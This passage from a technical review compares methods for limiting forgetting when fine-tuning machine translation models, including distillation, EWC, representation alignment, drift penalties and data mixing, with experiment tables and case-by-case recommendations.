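The KL divergence between the reference model's token probabilities and the new model's is zero when the two models agree. If the reference model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the new model gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is about 0.23. Using it to limit forgetting requires the reference model's probabilities at every training step, which adds a pass through a second model. With LoRA, the engineer can get these probabilities by switching off the added matrices.

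In their 2019 experiments, Thompson and colleagues compared distillation directly with EWC. Their version of distillation mixed the two objectives while training on the patents. The table shows BLEU on general text for the best settings that did not lower quality on patents.

| Direction | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | Distillation | EWC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 24.2 | 5.7 | 9.0 | 16.2 |
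| German–English | 29.6 | 10.0 | 23.3 | 26.6 |
| English–Russian | 23.3 | 8.1 | 11.8 | 16.8 |
| Russian–English | 28.6 | 10.4 | 21.2 | 21.5 |
| English–Chinese | 39.5 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 24.1 |
| Chinese–English | 43.5 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 28.7 |

Distillation did not help Chinese. One likely reason is that it constrained the model's outputs only on patents, while the quality it needed to preserve was on news, subtitles and United Nations documents. Recent work on language models applies the penalty to old data instead. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that a KL penalty on old data prevents forgetting better than ordinary training on the same data. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) combined a KL penalty with a stand-in for the original training data during LoRA fine-tuning. With $\beta=0.001$, the models learned as much as with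 standard fine-tuning and forgot on average less than a seventh as much. With $\beta=0.01$, they forgot almost nothing and learned slightly less. Neither paper's evidence comes from multilingual translation.

Constraining a model's outputs can also limit drift. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiment with invented places, distillation from the model's earlier version greatly reduced forgetting. It also kept the drift of known places as low when the invented places had realistic names as when they had random identifiers. A general penalty on weight movement did not have the same benefit.

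### Aligning and anchoring representations

Liu and Niehues tested three ways of making a model represent translations of the same sentence alike. One trains a small classifier to identify the source language from the representations and trains the model to defeat it. Another pulls the vectors of translations together, relying on the translation loss to stop all vectors from becoming identical. The contrastive method pulls translations together and pushes unrelated sentences apart. For a sentence $s$ with translation $t$ in a batch $B$, its loss is

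$$L_{\text{align}}=-\log\frac{e^{\text{sim}(h_s,h_t)/\tau}}{\sum_{v\in B}e^{\text{sim}(h_s,h_v)/\tau}}$$

where sim is cosine similarity and $\tau$ sets how strongly the closest rivals count. With $\tau=0.1$ and a similarity of 0.8 to the translation, rivals at 0.3 and 0.1 give a loss of under 0.01. Moving the nearer rival to 0.75 raises the loss to 0.47.

They applied all three to the encoders of the M2M-124 models during fine-tuning on the large Southeast Asian dataset. On unseen pairs, alignment turned the smaller model's loss of 7.5 COMET points into a gain of over 10. The larger model had not lost quality on these pairs, and alignment added only 0.8 to 1.5 points. None of the methods helped with unseen source languages. Translation into Indonesian, the unseen target, still lost more than ten points with every method, though the classifier version did somewhat better than the others.

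Liu and Niehues tested only the contrastive method on Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, applying it to a middle layer. The clearest gains were again on unseen pairs. On unseen target languages, Llama's COMET score was 80.3, compared with 79.6 for ordinary fine-tuning, and Qwen did not improve significantly. They think alignment breaks the false link between a source language and English. If the representations of German and Czech sentences are nearly the same, the model can no longer use the source language to predict the output language. Alignment does not help when a language token has stopped working in the decoder.

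Large gains in alignment can bring little or no improvement in translation quality. Liu and Niehues (2025), in *Middle-Layer Representation Alignment for Cross-Lingual Transfer in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, measured how often a sentence's closest match in another language was its translation. Alignment raised this rate from 55.3% to 84.5% in Llama 3 and from 38.8% to 75.6% in Qwen2.5. Llama gained 1.1 COMET points when translating from English into three unseen languages, while Qwen gained none and lost 0.8 points in the directions it had trained on.

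These methods change where the representations of different languages sit relative to one another, and they may cause large drift from the reference model. Their gains on unseen language pairs are therefore not evidence that preventing drift prevents forgetting.

Nakai, Chikkala and colleagues (2025), in *TRepLiNa*, came closer to testing that idea. They fine-tuned the eight-billion-parameter Aya-23 to translate Bhili, Gondi and Mundari into Hindi and Santali into English, with about 20,000 sentence pairs each. If $A$ is the new language and $B$ is Hindi or English, the loss they describe is

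$$L=L_{\text{MT}}+\lambda\left(1-\text{CKA}(H_A,H_B)\right)+\mu\,\lVert H^{\text{ref}}_B-H_B\rVert^2$$

The CKA term makes the two languages' representations at layer 15 more similar. The last term penalises drift in the Hindi or English representations, so that most of the change occurs in those of the new language. The scores combine BLEU and chrF, weighted 60 to 40.

| Direction | Ordinary fine-tuning | Drift penalty only | CKA and drift penalty |
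|---|---|---|---|
| Bhili–Hindi | 48.01 | 48.02 | 47.96 |
| Gondi–Hindi | 36.25 | 36.18 | 36.26 |
| Mundari–Hindi | 33.36 | 33.45 | 34.24 |
| Santali–English | 32.14 | 32.28 | 33.02 |

Nakai and colleagues' best gains were under one point, measured on the same 500 sentences they used to choose the best checkpoint. The drift penalty alone changed almost nothing, and their published formula may explain why. It blocks the gradient through the current representation, and the reference representation has no trainable weights, so the penalty as written could not affect training, though this may be only a notation error. They did not test whether Aya-23 kept its ability to translate between Hindi, English and its other languages, which a drift penalty is meant to protect.

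### Comparisons that exist and one that is missing

In translation experiments, distillation on the new data did worse than EWC, and data mixing did better. Liu and Niehues compared alignment only with ordinary fine-tuning, and Nakai and colleagues did the same with their drift penalty. None of these experiments compares a drift penalty with data mixing, EWC or distillation on how well a translation model keeps its old languages. So there is no evidence that holding representations still protects quality better than those methods, and there is some reason to doubt it. Si and Qin's image classifiers kept their old accuracy by training on old examples, and adding a drift penalty only slowed new learning.

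The margin identity suggests why penalizing changes in output probabilities may work better than penalizing representation drift. A drift penalty restricts even representation changes that leave every word's margin the same, and it misses damage from changes to the output layer. A penalty on the output probabilities responds to any change in them, wherever in the network it began. Both penalties protect the model only on inputs similar to those the engineer applies them to, so the choice of inputs may matter more than the choice of penalty.

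The missing experiment would fine-tune M2M-124 on one dataset and compare four uses of the same thousand old sentences per language: as extra training data, to calculate EWC's importance values, as inputs for distillation, and as anchors for a drift penalty. Comparing quality in the old directions at an equal gain in the new ones would show which use best limits forgetting.

### Choosing by case

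**A new domain in one language pair.** The best-supported choice is to fine-tune on an equal mixture of new-domain sentences and random general sentences from the same pair. Choosing the general sentences for vocabulary coverage gave little extra benefit. If general quality still falls, the team can add EWC and vary $\lambda$. A larger $\varepsilon$ for the output layer is also easy to try. The domain experiments covered only one language pair, so a team with a multilingual model should also include sentences in its other languages. If the model is a language model, monolingual paragraphs are worth including when users need control over formality or translate whole documents.

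If a team is adding a new target language and has only unlabelled text and a language model, freezing the most important half of the columns is a sensible start. The team should then test the old target languages as well as English, and add old sentence pairs for any that get worse. A model with language tokens needs examples for every old target language, because alignment did not prevent forgetting in Indonesian. If a language model answers in the wrong language on unseen pairs, Liu and Niehues recommend fine-tuning with instructions in the target language before trying alignment.

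If the team has no access to the old data, it can use the reference model to produce a substitute. The team collects ordinary text in the old languages, has the reference model translate it, removes empty and off-target output, and mixes the rest into the new data. Bérard's recovery with 100 machine-translated sentences per language suggests that the set can be small. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar practice for a general language model, using text from the unmodified model alongside some of its original training data. The team can also penalise departures from the reference model's probabilities on the substitute data.

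If even suitable text is scarce, the team can penalize all weight changes equally, which requires no data. Selective freezing requires little data, and Yamaguchi and colleagues got almost the same results when they chose which columns to freeze using Alpaca, a public dataset, instead of the model's own training data. Translations generated by the reference model repeat its errors, so the team should leave out translation directions in which it was already failing and use human translations for the test set.
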